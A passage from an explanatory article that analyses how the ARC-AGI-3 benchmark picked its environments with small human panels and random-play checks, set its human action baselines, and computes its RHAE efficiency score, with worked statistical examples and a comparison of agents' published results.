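The Foundation also used these small panels to decide which environments to keep. About ten people tried each candidate environment, which was eligible for the benchmark if at least two of them solved it independently. In its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation calls this the minimum "easy for humans" threshold.

Solving an environment meant completing every level on a first run, so partial completions didn't count. If ten people had each finished all but the last level, the environment would have failed. Having two solvers didn't guarantee that an environment would be kept, because the designers also ruled out environments that were too similar to others or too easy to win by luck.

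### How designers built and repaired an environment

Each environment went through four stages. In the specification stage, a developer described the idea and the team reviewed it before anyone wrote code. In the internal stage, the developer built a prototype and tried it on colleagues. The external stage was the test with members of the public in San Francisco. An environment that passed moved to the final stage, "done", and the Foundation could assign it to one of the three sets.

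Developers got more done with three or four environments under way at different stages, although the studio had expected each developer to finish one before starting the next. Thinking of a new idea was often harder than programming it.

If fewer than two people solved an environment, it went back to its developer. The team first looked at the share of players who completed each level. A sharp drop at one level often meant that a rule was unclear or that the difficulty had jumped by accident. The team then watched replays of that level to see where people got stuck.

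The results for cd82, an environment with six levels, are an example of such data. ARC Prize reports that 2 of its 11 players couldn't get past level 2, while most who did went on to solve the whole environment. The published results list eight players who completed all six levels and two who completed exactly two, so those two apparently got stuck on the third. The list includes only the top ten, so the eleventh player completed at most two levels. Everyone who completed the third level therefore solved the whole environment. ARC Prize concludes that cd82 is hard at the start but not hard overall, and that a developer improving it would change only the early levels.

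Eight players solved cd82, so it didn't need repair. Other environments passed with much worse drop-offs. In su15, three of 13 players completed all nine levels and nobody else got beyond the fourth. In bp35, six of 14 players completed at least eight of the nine levels, but only two completed the last one. The Foundation could have treated either pattern as a fault to fix, but the two-solver rule didn't require it to.

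Some environments changed after the launch. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public environments on 14 April, the day the Foundation published its human results. They include sp80, which only two of 12 people had solved. The changelog gives version codes but no description of the changes and no record of new tests with people. The changes may be small fixes, but the human results strictly apply only to the versions people played.

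### Keeping out levels that luck can win

The Foundation also needed to exclude levels that a player could win without understanding anything. The 2025 preview had several such levels. Rudakov and colleagues ran a program that chose its actions at random, and it completed three levels in the public preview environments and six in the hidden ones. A language model agent they used for comparison completed only five levels in the hidden environments.

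For the full benchmark, the Foundation ran random players on every environment. The random player was not supposed to win any level in a first run of up to 50,000 moves, or any level after the tutorial in a second run of a million moves. A third run, also of a million moves, covered all levels and was mainly for finding crashes and display errors. The studio had replaced the commercial game engine Unity with its own faster software, which was meant to produce at least 1,000 frames a second. At that speed, a million moves takes roughly a quarter of an hour.

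Random play may be able to win a level even if a run of a million moves contains no win. Suppose each attempt at the level lasts 100 moves, so the run contains 10,000 attempts. If random play wins one attempt in 10,000 on average, the run still has a 37% chance of containing no win.

The engineers therefore also calculated the odds of winning by random play directly. Their software starts from the beginning of a level, tries every available action, and records each new state of the game as a point on a map, with an arrow for each action. Routes that lead to the same state meet at the same point. From a complete map, the engineers can calculate the exact probability that a random player wins. If a level has too many states to map fully, they can still calculate limits on that probability. They accepted a level if random play would win it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

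Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, which is about 28 times the limit. A program making random attempts would have an even chance of winning at least once in 246 attempts, compared with almost 7,000 at the limit. The Foundation tolerates such odds in tutorial levels, but that exception doesn't fit the first random run, which was supposed to cover tutorials too. If an attempt lasts about 100 moves, random play would have about a 75% chance of winning the level within 50,000 moves. ls20 dates from the preview, so it may be older than the test.

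The 1-in-10,000 limit protects only against random play, and a systematic search can do much better without understanding the environment any better. Rudakov and colleagues built a program that maps the screens it has seen and prioritises actions it hasn't tried. In eight-hour runs on the preview environments, it completed a median of 14 public and 16 hidden levels, compared with three and six for random play. The Foundation relies on action counts to penalise this kind of search.

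Human testers are very unlikely to solve an environment by pressing keys at random. If the five later levels of a six-level environment are all at the limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a random win, a random player has one chance in 10²⁰ of winning them all with a single try at each. Two people who solved an environment must therefore have understood a good deal of it, though the Foundation may still have been lucky in who was on the panel.

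### What two successes out of ten can certify

Two solvers prove that some people can solve an environment without training, but not that most people can.

Suppose a share *p* of the people who might come to the testing centre can solve a given environment. The chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10} - 10p(1-p)^{9}$$

The formula calculates the chance that at least two people solve the environment by subtracting the chances of zero solvers and exactly one solver from 1. The table's last column gives the chance that an environment passes if the Foundation tests it, unchanged, on up to three separate panels.

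| Share who can solve it | Passes with one panel | Passes with up to three panels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 24% |
| 10% | 26% | 60% |
| 20% | 62% | 95% |
| 30% | 85% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |

The rule almost never rejects an environment that half of people can solve, but it is much less reliable at keeping out hard ones. An environment that only one in ten people can solve still passes about one time in four.

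If exactly two of ten people solve an environment, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of people who can solve it runs from about 3% to 56%. So it's possible that almost nobody can solve it, or that slightly more than half of people can.

Larger panels also make an environment more likely to pass, and some panels had more than ten people. An environment that 10% of people can solve has a 26% chance of getting at least two solvers from a panel of ten, and a 42% chance from a panel of 14, the number who played bp35. ARC Prize hasn't explained why some environments had more plays than others. If it had kept testing until a second person succeeded, almost any solvable environment would have passed eventually. The published accounts don't suggest that it did this, but they don't give a rule for when to stop testing.

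Of the 25 public environments, 20 had at least four solvers, well above the minimum. The doubt about lucky passes mainly concerns the environments with the fewest solvers, such as bp35 and sp80, and any similar hidden environments.

### Selecting 135 environments from 414 candidates

The Foundation tested 414 candidate environments and kept 135, about one in three. It hasn't published how many it dropped because too few people solved them. It is also unclear whether a revised environment counts as a new candidate.

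When a panel's results decide which environments are kept, those same results make the kept environments look easier than they are. If 10% of people can solve each of 100 candidates and 50% can solve each of another 100, about 26 of the harder candidates and 99 of the easier ones would pass one round of testing. About a fifth of the resulting benchmark would be environments that 90% of people can't solve.

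The records of those 26 would also overstate how often people solve them. An average of 2.3 out of ten testers would have solved each one, because the Foundation would have dropped every hard environment with fewer than two solvers. With ten new testers, the average would fall to one, and only about seven of the 26 would pass again. The easier environments would do about as well as before.

A revised environment may deserve to pass its retest because the developer fixed a confusing rule and more people can now solve it. But each retest uses a new panel, which also gives the environment another chance to pass by luck. Even if the revisions make no difference, an environment that 10% of people can solve has a 60% chance of passing within three panels.

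Comparing results before and after revision wouldn't show whether the revisions helped. Environments went back to their developers because they had bad results, and some of those results were due to bad luck, so the average would improve on a second test even if nobody had changed anything. To measure the effect of the revisions, the Foundation would need to test the final versions on new people and keep every environment regardless of the outcome, which it hasn't reported doing.

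Another benchmark, *Continual-ARC* (2026), aimed for games about as hard as ARC-AGI-3's public environments. It kept 25 of 28 candidate games written by AI agents, chosen so that Kimi, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 28% of the levels in both the chosen games and the public environments. The match weakened in a second measurement through Moonshot's own servers, where Kimi solved 27% of levels in the chosen games and 33% in the public environments. The gap is only about one standard error, so it could be chance, and the change of servers may also have contributed. But *Continual-ARC* points out that the games were selected using the same measurements that showed the original match.

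Based on the published solve counts for ARC-AGI-3's public set, roughly two or three of the 25 environments would fail with a new panel of ten testers because fewer than two people would solve them. This assumes that each environment's observed solve rate is its true rate. The chance of failing is 57% for bp35 and 48% for sp80. These figures are uncertain because nearly all the solve rates come from only 10 to 15 people.

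An environment that failed with a fresh panel would still be solvable, since two people have already solved it. For the semi-private set, ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the 55 environments with its provider's own memory features, which is separate evidence that every one of them can be won. Leaving one level unfinished in an environment with six to ten levels lowers that environment's score by at least 18 points and the average by at least 0.3, which is more than a 99.9% average allows. Astra must therefore have completed every level, provided that the hidden environments have at most ten levels each, like the public ones. This rules out broken or unwinnable levels, but it doesn't show how many people could win them.

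### Are the hidden environments harder than the public ones?

The Foundation has given opposite answers about whether the private sets are harder than the public set. Its April 2026 technical report describes the private sets as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" than the public set, but the official testing policy on ARC Prize's website in November 2026 states that "The public demo is harder than the Semi-Private set."

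The policy's sentence is part of a check on AI systems that outside developers submit. ARC Prize compares a system's scores on the public and semi-private sets, and accepts the result if they are within 15 percentage points of each other. It expects the semi-private score to be higher, which is consistent with the difficulty the policy states, so it's unlikely that somebody just swapped two words by accident. The writer may still have had the facts backwards.

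AI scores from the middle of the year fit the technical report better. In June, ARC Prize's series of posts *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the model scored 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize attributed the difference to the public set's easier design. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set with the official test software, compared with an official score of 7.8%.

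These differences are weaker evidence than they look, because each public environment makes up 4% of the public score. Opus 4.8's lead of 3.5 points could come from doing very well on a single environment, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead could come from doing very well on the equivalent of one and a half.

The order may have reversed for stronger models. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model scored 30.16% in July and completed five public environments that no model had beaten before. The Decoder reported that AI models had solved six of the 25 public environments in total, or 24%. This is only weak evidence of a reversal, because ARC Prize's page doesn't give Opus 5's public score, and partial credit on the other environments could have lifted it above 30%.

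A reversal could happen if the public set has easier early levels but also a few environments that are exceptionally hard to finish. Weak models, which earn most of their points on early levels, would do better on the public set. A strong model that finished nearly everything else would lose up to 4 points for each public environment it couldn't solve, but less than 2 points for each semi-private one. Failing three such public environments could lower its score by 12 points, which is within the policy's 15-point allowance. This would reconcile the two statements for AI, but ARC Prize hasn't offered this explanation.

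The new versions of public environments in April don't explain the change. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did better on the public set after that date.

Outsiders can't check the claim about people, because ARC Prize has published individual human results only for the public environments. It reports only aggregate scores for the two hidden sets, according to a database entry by Stanford's AIMS lab, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*.

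One clue is ARC Prize's statement in the April post that at least two people, "typically five or more," had solved each environment. Since 110 of the 135 environments are hidden, that description, if accurate, must apply mostly to them. But the median public environment also had five solvers. If the hidden environments were much harder for people than the public ones, they should have had fewer solvers, unless "typically" was meant loosely or the extra difficulty made people take more actions rather than fail more often.

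The Foundation had the human results for every environment when it sorted the environments into sets. It could settle the matter by publishing how many people played and solved each hidden environment, without revealing anything about how the games work.

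## Whose action count serves as the human baseline

The sessions in San Francisco also provided the human baseline, the number of actions that counts as human performance on a level. People's counts for the same environment vary a lot. In its charts of the 2025 preview, ARC Prize cut the scale off at 600 actions and noted that some people had needed more. The Foundation first used the second-lowest count for each level as the baseline, and on 14 April 2026 it switched to a kind of median.

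### Four reference points for a level

Suppose five people complete a level on their first run, using 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60 actions, and somebody who already knew the rules could do it in 12. There are four numbers that could reasonably serve as a standard:

- The optimal playthrough, 12, is the fewest actions needed by a player who fully understands the level. The Foundation estimates this number from actual play, so the true minimum may be lower.
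- The best first run, 18, is the lowest count by anyone new to the environment.
- The second-best first run, 22, was the baseline at launch.
- The upper median first run, 30, is the baseline now. It is the middle count when everyone who completed the level is ranked from fewest actions to most.

If a sixth person finished in 95 actions, the two middle counts would be 30 and 41. The Foundation would use 41, the higher of the two, which is why it calls the median "upper". This rule slightly favours AI systems, because a higher baseline is easier to match.

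The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, plots the first three of these reference points for each level of ls20 and estimates the number of actions used for exploration as the gap between the first two.

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), a paper on an AI agent for these environments, reports that the current baselines for the whole public set total 17,135 actions over 183 levels, while the shortest known route takes 5,499. The researchers replayed that route to confirm that it works, but they don't know how its creator found it, and shorter routes may exist. The baseline total is therefore at least 3.1 times the minimum. The ratio is much higher on some levels. For example, the baseline for the last level of tr87 is 146 actions, and the researchers' agent completed it in 24.

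### Why the Foundation changed the baseline

The Foundation originally chose the second-best run to exclude what it called "the outlier winner". One tester in ten may be exceptionally good at a particular puzzle or happen to try the right thing first, and hardly anyone else could match that tester's action count.

Critics objected online that the second-best player is not an ordinary person either. Chollet replied that the baseline was very achievable and that most people in the discussion would do much better. Those people may well have been good at puzzles, but the baseline is demanding for the group that set it. If all ten testers complete a level, only one beats the second-best count.

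The ARC Prize Foundation said it made the change to reduce the effect of luck, citing the level where a blind early choice could make it impossible to match the minimum action count. The Foundation accepts that many environments naturally involve imperfect information, but it objected to a baseline so tight that one unlucky choice could dominate a player's score.

In a level with two doors and nothing to show which one leads to the goal, players who choose correctly might need 20 actions and the others 50. If ten people complete the level, at least two will almost certainly have chosen correctly, so the second-best count, which serves as the baseline, is 20. An AI system that reasons perfectly but opens the wrong door needs 50 actions, 2.5 times the baseline.

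The upper median of ten people is the sixth-lowest count. In this example it is 50 if at most five people chose correctly, which has a 62% chance, and 20 otherwise. The new rule therefore helps the unlucky player, but the baseline now depends on how many testers were lucky. The rule works better when most people guess wrong. With four doors, the upper median would be 50 in 98% of cases, while the second-best count would still be 20 about three times out of four.

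On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation also raised the maximum score for a single level. It estimated that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to both human and AI scores.

Half a point was large relative to AI models' scores at the time. The March version of the technical report lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.25%, while Lehmann and colleagues give its verified result as 0.51%. The new baseline probably explains most of the difference. Because the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions, raising the baselines by about 40% would double a very low score.

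### Where the change makes a difference

ARC Prize's scoring page gives two examples of the new rule: third place sets the baseline when either four or five people complete a level. The table extends the rule to other numbers of people and gives the chance that another person who completes the level would need no more actions than the baseline. For place *k* among *n* people, this chance is *k*/(*n* + 1), assuming that the new person comes from the same population and that there are no ties.

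| People who completed the level | Baseline at launch | Chance of matching it | Baseline since 14 April | Chance of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2nd | 67% | 2nd | 67% |
| 3 | 2nd | 50% | 2nd | 50% |
| 4 | 2nd | 40% | 3rd | 60% |
| 5 | 2nd | 33% | 3rd | 50% |
| 6 | 2nd | 29% | 4th | 57% |
| 10 | 2nd | 18% | 6th | 55% |
| 15 | 2nd | 13% | 8th | 50% |

The change matters only if at least four people completed the level. In the earlier example with counts of 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60, the baseline rises from 22 to 30. If only the three fastest people had finished, the baseline would be 22 under both rules.

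The change made no difference on 11 levels in the public set, each completed by only two or three people, according to ARC Prize's list of how many levels each person completed. Two people completed the last level of bp35, and three completed the last level of ka59. Two or three completed each of the last two levels of g50t and sp80, and three completed the last five levels of su15. On another 24 levels, four or five people finished, so the baseline moved from second place to third. It moved by at least two places on the remaining 148.

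These numbers assume that the Foundation calculates its baselines from the 342 playthroughs it has published, which it hasn't confirmed. ARC Prize's changelog gives some reason for caution, because it lists ka59, sp80 and su15 among the environments that received new versions on the day of the change.

ARC Prize illustrated the human results with a chart of how many actions testers had used as they progressed through the environment re86. Of the eleven people who played it, at least ten completed the first two levels, eight completed the next four, and five completed the last two. The baseline therefore moved from second place to sixth on levels 1 and 2, fifth on levels 3 to 6, and third on levels 7 and 8.

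The table also shows that the original rule, the second-best count, becomes stricter as more people complete a level, a problem ARC Prize didn't mention. In lp85, which 54 people played, at least 15 completed every level, so the second-best player was near the top of a large group. On the last level of bp35, the second-best player was also the slowest. An AI system faced a harder standard in lp85 simply because more people had played it. The upper median mostly removes this effect, although it is still more lenient when the number of people is even, especially when it is two.

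### No single person has to match the baseline

The Foundation ranks people separately on every level, so the baseline for an environment usually combines several people's results. The Decoder described the launch baseline as "the second-best performer out of ten first-time players per environment," which sounds as if one person's whole run set the standard.

The following example has five players who all complete three levels.

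| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 10 | 40 | 60 | 110 |
| Player B | 12 | 55 | 45 | 112 |
| Player C | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Player D | 15 | 35 | 80 | 130 |
| Player E | 30 | 50 | 40 | 120 |
| Best count per level | 10 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Second-best per level | 12 | 35 | 45 | 92 |
| Upper median per level | 15 | 40 | 50 | 105 |

The second-best counts on each level add up to 92 actions, fewer than any of the five players used in total. The original baseline was therefore better than any player's full run, even though it excluded the best count on each level.

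The upper medians add up to 105, close to the players' typical total of 112, but none of the five players matched the baseline on all three levels. Player C had the lowest total but was slow on the first level, and Player A was slow on the third. A player with a 55% chance of matching the baseline on each level would have about a 3% chance of matching it on all six levels of a short environment, if the levels were independent. The real chance is probably higher, since someone who does well on one level is likely to do well on the next.

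Combining results this way makes sense because levels differ greatly in length, so a comparison of totals would mostly reflect the longest ones. But it also means that an AI system that matches the baseline on every level has been more consistent than a typical person.

The published playthroughs are complete runs, so researchers can check whether anyone matched the baseline throughout a given environment. They can't check this across environments because the files don't show which runs came from the same person. Lehmann and colleagues give this as their reason for not trying to construct a human player for the whole public set.

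### The median covers only people who finished

ARC Prize announced that the baseline had moved to the "median player per level." *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that lets AI models play the environments visually, defines it more precisely as the upper median among first-time players "who completed that level", so people who gave up or ran out of time don't affect it.

This makes a large difference on the last level of sp80. Only two of the twelve players finished it, so the slower of those two is the "median", even though the median player among all twelve didn't finish. In r11l, all ten players completed every level, so the baseline is the median of everyone tested.

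Most environments are in between. If the Foundation took the upper median of everyone who played and ranked non-finishers last, 19 of the 25 public environments would have no baseline for their final level.

Leaving out people who didn't finish almost certainly lowers the baseline. Many of them had already used a lot of actions, and others had failed to work out the rules. If they had continued until they succeeded, most would probably have used more actions than average. The effect grows on later levels. Six of 13 people completed level 4 of su15, but only three completed any level after that. The baseline for later levels therefore represents a smaller and probably more skilled group, and those levels also count most in the score.

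The Foundation couldn't include everyone in the baseline, because a person who never completed a level has no action count for it. Treating all of these people as infinitely slow would be too harsh on those who stopped because they were bored or short of time. The scoring page describes the baseline as "typical proficient human performance," which is fair and more accurate than calling it the median player's performance.

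Lehmann and colleagues' method compares AI agents with everyone who played. They ranked runs by the number of levels completed, breaking ties by the number of actions used up to the last completed level. For each public environment, they calculated the share of human runs that an agent beat, counting a tie as half, and then averaged these shares. They used 340 of the published runs.

For strong agents, the result is similar to the official score. Their own agent, running on Opus 4.8, scored 88.49 officially and beat about 86% of human runs. Weak agents look better in this comparison. An agent called OpenClaw, using Opus 4.7, scored 5.20 officially but beat about 16% of human runs. Part of the difference comes from the official score's steep penalty for extra actions. The rest arises because the official baseline excludes people who completed few levels.

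Data on how efficiently people played have the same limitation. The technical report compares human action counts with the baseline for 1,614 level completions from 340 sessions, which excludes levels that people failed to complete. A large share of the completions must match or beat the baseline whatever the players' ability, because the same people set it. If the Foundation used these sessions to calculate the baselines, this share is at least 56%, since the upper median is always at or just past the middle of the ranking. The distribution shows how much people differ from one another, but it can't show whether they are efficient in any absolute sense.

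### How much does chance affect the baseline?

Some critics call the baseline very noisy because it is close to the optimal action count in some environments and far above it in others. That difference alone doesn't prove the baseline is noisy. A level that introduces a hidden rule requires more exploration than one that repeats familiar rules, so its baseline should be further from the optimum. How noisy the baseline is depends on how much it would change if the Foundation tested new people.

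When only a few people complete a level, their median action count could be far from the true median, meaning the median among everyone in the population who could complete it. If ten people complete the level, there is a 98% chance that the true median lies between the second-lowest and second-highest counts. With five people, there is a 94% chance that it lies between the lowest and the highest. With two, that chance is only 50%. The counts for the last levels of bp35 and sp80 are therefore very weak evidence of the true median.

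The size of the error depends on how much people's action counts differ. If counts for a level follow a log-normal distribution and typically differ from the median by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the baseline would typically be off by about 50% with two people, 25% with five, and just under 20% with ten.

Many of these errors cancel out in a model's overall score, which averages over 55 environments. If the baselines were off by 25% in each environment, independently of the others, a model that should score 30% would typically score about two points too high or too low. Errors within an environment cancel out less, because the same people often set several of its baselines. In su15, the same three people set the baselines for the last five levels. If they happened to be unusually efficient, all five baselines are probably too strict.

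Chance has less effect on comparisons between AI models, since all of them are scored against the same baselines. It matters more when judging whether a model matches human performance, but only if the model's action count is close to the baseline. A model that needs half as many actions as the baseline would still be ahead of humans if the baseline were 25% too high.

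## How action counts become a percentage score

ARC Prize's official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), compares an AI agent's action count with the human baseline on every level and averages the results. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it play.

### The formulas

The Foundation's technical report defines the launch version in three steps. The score for a single level is

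$$S_{l,e} = \min\left(1, \frac{h_{l,e}}{a_{l,e}}\right)^2$$

Here *h* is the human baseline for level *l* of environment *e*, and *a* is the number of actions the agent took to complete the level. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 0.25, or 25%. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0.

The score for an environment with *n* levels is a weighted average:

$$E_e = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_{l,e}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

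The weight of each level is its number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first.

The total score is the plain average over all environments in the set *D*, which contains |*D*| of them:

$$T = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{e \in D} E_e$$

On 14 April 2026, the day it switched to the upper median as the baseline, the Foundation also changed the first two formulas. *VISTA*, which used the official scoring software, gives them as

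$$S_{l,e} = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h_{l,e}}{a_{l,e}}\right)^2\right)$$

$$E_e = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}, \; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_{l,e}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

where *k* is the number of levels the agent completed. An agent can now earn up to 115% on a level by beating the baseline, but its score for the environment can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

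The technical report sets *n* to 5 for every environment, although it states elsewhere that each has at least six levels. The discrepancy doesn't affect the method, and five levels are convenient for examples.

ARC Prize added the square and the weights to its toolkit on 9 March, 16 days before the launch, according to the toolkit's version history (ARC Prize, 2026). Until then, the toolkit used the unsquared ratio of baseline to actions and counted all levels equally.

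### A worked example

Suppose an agent plays a five-level environment, beats the baseline on level 2, is slow on level 3 and never completes level 5.

| Level (and weight) | Baseline | Agent's actions | Level score at launch | Level score since April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

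The weights add up to 15. With the launch formula, the environment score is

$$\frac{1(1) + 2(1) + 3(0.25) + 4(1) + 5(0)}{15} = \frac{7.75}{15} = 51.7\%$$

On level 2, the square of 20/16 is 1.5625, which the April formula reduces to 1.15. The sum rises to 8.05 and the score to 53.7%. The limit for completing four of five levels is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it has no effect here.

The failure on level 5 lowers the score by 33.3 points and the slow play on level 3 lowers it by 15, while the bonus on level 2 adds only 2.

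Other reasonable formulas would give the same agent very different results. Without the square, the launch score would be 56.7%. With the square but equal weights, it would be 65%, and a simple count of completed levels would give 80%.

### Does the 1.15 limit apply to the ratio or the score?

The Foundation's descriptions of the April change don't make clear whether the new limit of 1.15 applies before or after the ratio is squared. The technical report's formula limits the ratio first and then squares it. With a limit of 1, the order makes no difference. With a limit of 1.15, the maximum level score would be 1.15², or 1.3225, if the limit applies before squaring, and 1.15 if it applies after. ARC Prize's notice of the change describes the new limit as "1.15x human baseline," which could mean either.

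The difference matters for an agent that does very well on most levels. Suppose it earns the maximum on levels 1 to 4 of a five-level environment. To score 100% overall, it needs a level score on level 5 of

$$\frac{15 - 10c}{5} = 3 - 2c$$

where *c* is the maximum level score. If *c* is 1.15, the agent needs 0.70 and can use about 20% more actions than the baseline. If *c* is 1.3225, it needs only 0.355 and can use 68% more.

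The toolkit's version history supports the stricter reading. Its 14 April entry records a change in the per-level score cap "from 100% to 115%", which describes the score, not the ratio. Courtis and colleagues also apply the 1.15 limit after squaring, and state that the official scorecards use this implementation. Zeng and colleagues give the same formula, and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper on DreamTeam, a team of cooperating AI agents, does too.

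Some published scores also match this reading. In one set of runs, Courtis and colleagues' agent scored 54.8% after completing four of the six levels of cn04, and 24.6% after completing three of the seven levels of g50t. Earning 1.15 on every completed level gives exactly these scores. With a maximum of 1.3225, they would have been 63.0% and 28.3%.

However, both scores exceed the April formula's maximums for these unfinished environments, which are 47.6% for cn04 and 21.4% for g50t. Courtis and colleagues apparently did not apply the limit based on completed levels to those runs, so the scores are good evidence of how they cap a level's score but weaker evidence of what the official software does. The version history is more direct and leaves little doubt that the maximum score for a level is 1.15.

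### What the two caps do

The Foundation caps level scores so that a single exploit, like the earlier example of winning a 20-action level in 2 actions, can't dominate the result. The squared ratio for that win is 100. Without a cap, an agent that won the first level of a six-level environment this way and failed the other five would score 476% for the environment.

ARC Prize observed that, under the original cap of 100%, a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score less than 100%, because the good levels earned no extra credit to offset the bad one. The higher cap was meant to fix this, so that a player who does well across an environment "is no longer penalized by a single, sub-par, level."

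This is true for early levels but not for late ones. The table shows how slow an agent can be on one level of a six-level environment if it earns the full 115% on the other five.

| The slow level | Most actions that still allow 100% |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Any number |
| 3 | 3.2 times the baseline |
| 4 | 1.7 times the baseline |
| 5 | 1.4 times the baseline |
| 6 | 1.3 times the baseline |

An agent that takes twice the baseline number of actions on the last level scores 89%, compared with 79% under the launch formula. Longer environments allow more extra actions on that level. With ten levels, an agent can take 75% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100%.

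Since the change in April, an agent can use more actions than the baseline on some levels and still score 100%, as long as it completes every level. In the same post, ARC Prize wrote that 100% means the AI matched or beat the median human's efficiency on every level, but that was true of the launch formula, which used a different baseline.

The second cap keeps the bonus from making up for unfinished levels. *Witness* (2026), which uses RHAE for its own set of puzzles, says that fast play on one level can be used to offset slow play on another, but "never to offset an unsolved level." Without this cap, an agent that earned 115% on the first four levels of a five-level environment and failed the last would score 76.7% instead of 66.7%.

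*Workspace Optimization* reports that DreamTeam scored 47.62% on r11l in one run, exactly the maximum for completing four of six levels. In a second run, DreamTeam completed more levels and scored 88.62%.

The critic momom2 objects that the caps "prevent measurement of super-human performance." This is largely correct. An agent that uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline already earns the maximum 115% on a level, so one that uses half as many scores no higher. To address this, *VISTA* lists total actions next to the score, and *Witness* reports both capped and uncapped scores.

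### Why later levels count more

The Foundation gives early levels less weight because agents can win some of them by chance. In an environment with seven levels, such as ls20, an agent that wins only the first level scores at most 3.6%, compared with 14.3% if all levels had equal weight.

The weights also reduce the effect of wasted actions on short levels, where each action changes the ratio a lot. In vc33, the technical report gives fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. If the baseline for the first level is 4, one wasted action lowers that level's score from 100% to 64%, while one on the sixth level lowers its score only to 96%. After weighting, the wasted action on the first level lowers the environment score by 1.3 points and the one on the sixth lowers it by 0.8. With equal weights, the one on the first level would lower it by 5.1 points.

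The Foundation could have avoided this problem by adding up all the actions in an environment and comparing the totals. It chose to score each level separately partly because separate scores show where an agent is weak. It also wanted to discourage agents from wasting actions on one level because they had some to spare in the total.

The weights have a drawback because an agent has to complete the levels in order. If it gets stuck on the third of six levels, it scores nothing on that level or the three after it, which are worth the most. Its maximum score is then 14.3%, although it completed a third of the levels.

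Early levels count for less in longer environments. The first two levels make up 14.3% of the weight in a six-level environment but 5.5% in a ten-level one. The puzzles in *Witness* have 20 levels each, so under this weighting the first five would contribute only 7% of the score. *Witness* instead uses the score for the first five levels as its main result and reports the score for all 20 separately.

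### The dispute over the square

The Foundation argues in its technical report that a plain ratio gives too much credit for inefficient play. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline would get 50%. Squaring the ratio lowers this to 25% and makes it easier to tell near-human play from much worse play.

| Agent's actions relative to the baseline | Completion only | Plain ratio | Squared ratio |
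|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 times | 100% | 77% | 59% |
| 1.5 times | 100% | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 100% | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 100% | 20% | 4% |

Critics consider the squaring too harsh on agents that succeed slowly. An agent that takes 13 actions where the baseline is 10 has clearly worked out the level, but it loses 41% of the credit. Momom2 writes that the formula punishes performance below the human level "quadratically for no reason." The Foundation explained why it penalises inefficiency more heavily than a plain ratio does, but not why it chose the square. An exponent of 1.5 would also penalise inefficiency more heavily, giving 35% to an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline. Success weighted by Path Length, the navigation measure that inspired the formula, doesn't square its ratio.

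On a single level, squaring the ratio changes the gap between two agents but not their order. Once scores are averaged across levels, it can change the order too. For example, if two levels have equal weight, agent A might need 1.5 times the baseline number of actions on both, while agent B matches the baseline on one and needs five times the baseline on the other. A leads 67% to 60% with the plain ratio, but B leads 52% to 44% when the ratio is squared.

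Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra actions were for. If B understood one level and won the other by trial and error, squaring rewards that understanding, as the Foundation intends. But if A understood both levels and ran a few more experiments on each, squaring ranks the better learner second.

Critics online also complain that the score combines how many levels an agent completes with how many actions it takes. An agent that matches the human baseline for actions but completes only the first three of six levels scores 28.6%, and so does an agent that completes all six levels with 87% more actions than the baseline. Most people would want to know which of these results a score represents, but they can't tell from the percentage.

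The problem is worse for low scores. If every environment had six levels, GPT-5.4 could have earned its launch score of 0.26% by matching the baseline on the first level of three of the 55 environments and completing nothing else, or by completing the first level of all 55 with 4.3 times as many actions as the baseline. With unsquared ratios and equal level weights, the first result would score 0.9% and the second 3.9%. Momom2 is right that the official score is most informative about agents close to human performance.

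The practical effect is smaller when agents are compared with one another. Courtis and colleagues tested their agent, OPINE-World, on the public environments and compared it with four agents by other teams, using the same scoring rules for all five.

| Agent | Levels completed (of 183) | Share of levels | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World with GPT-5.5 | 176 | 96% | 84.3% |
| OPINE-World with Opus 4.8 | 160 | 87% | 78.4% |
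| baseline1 | 146 | 80% | 63.7% |
| OPINE-World with Opus 4.8, without its method for guiding exploration | 126 | 69% | 58.2% |
| NOOA | 118 | 64% | 50.2% |
| DreamTeam | 98 | 54% | 38.1% |
| Continual | 86 | 47% | 22.2% |

These agents rank in the same order by completed levels as by official score, but the gaps between them differ. Continual completed about half as many levels as the best agent but scored about a quarter as much. This is partly because of the square and partly because the levels an agent fails to complete are always the last ones, which have the most weight.

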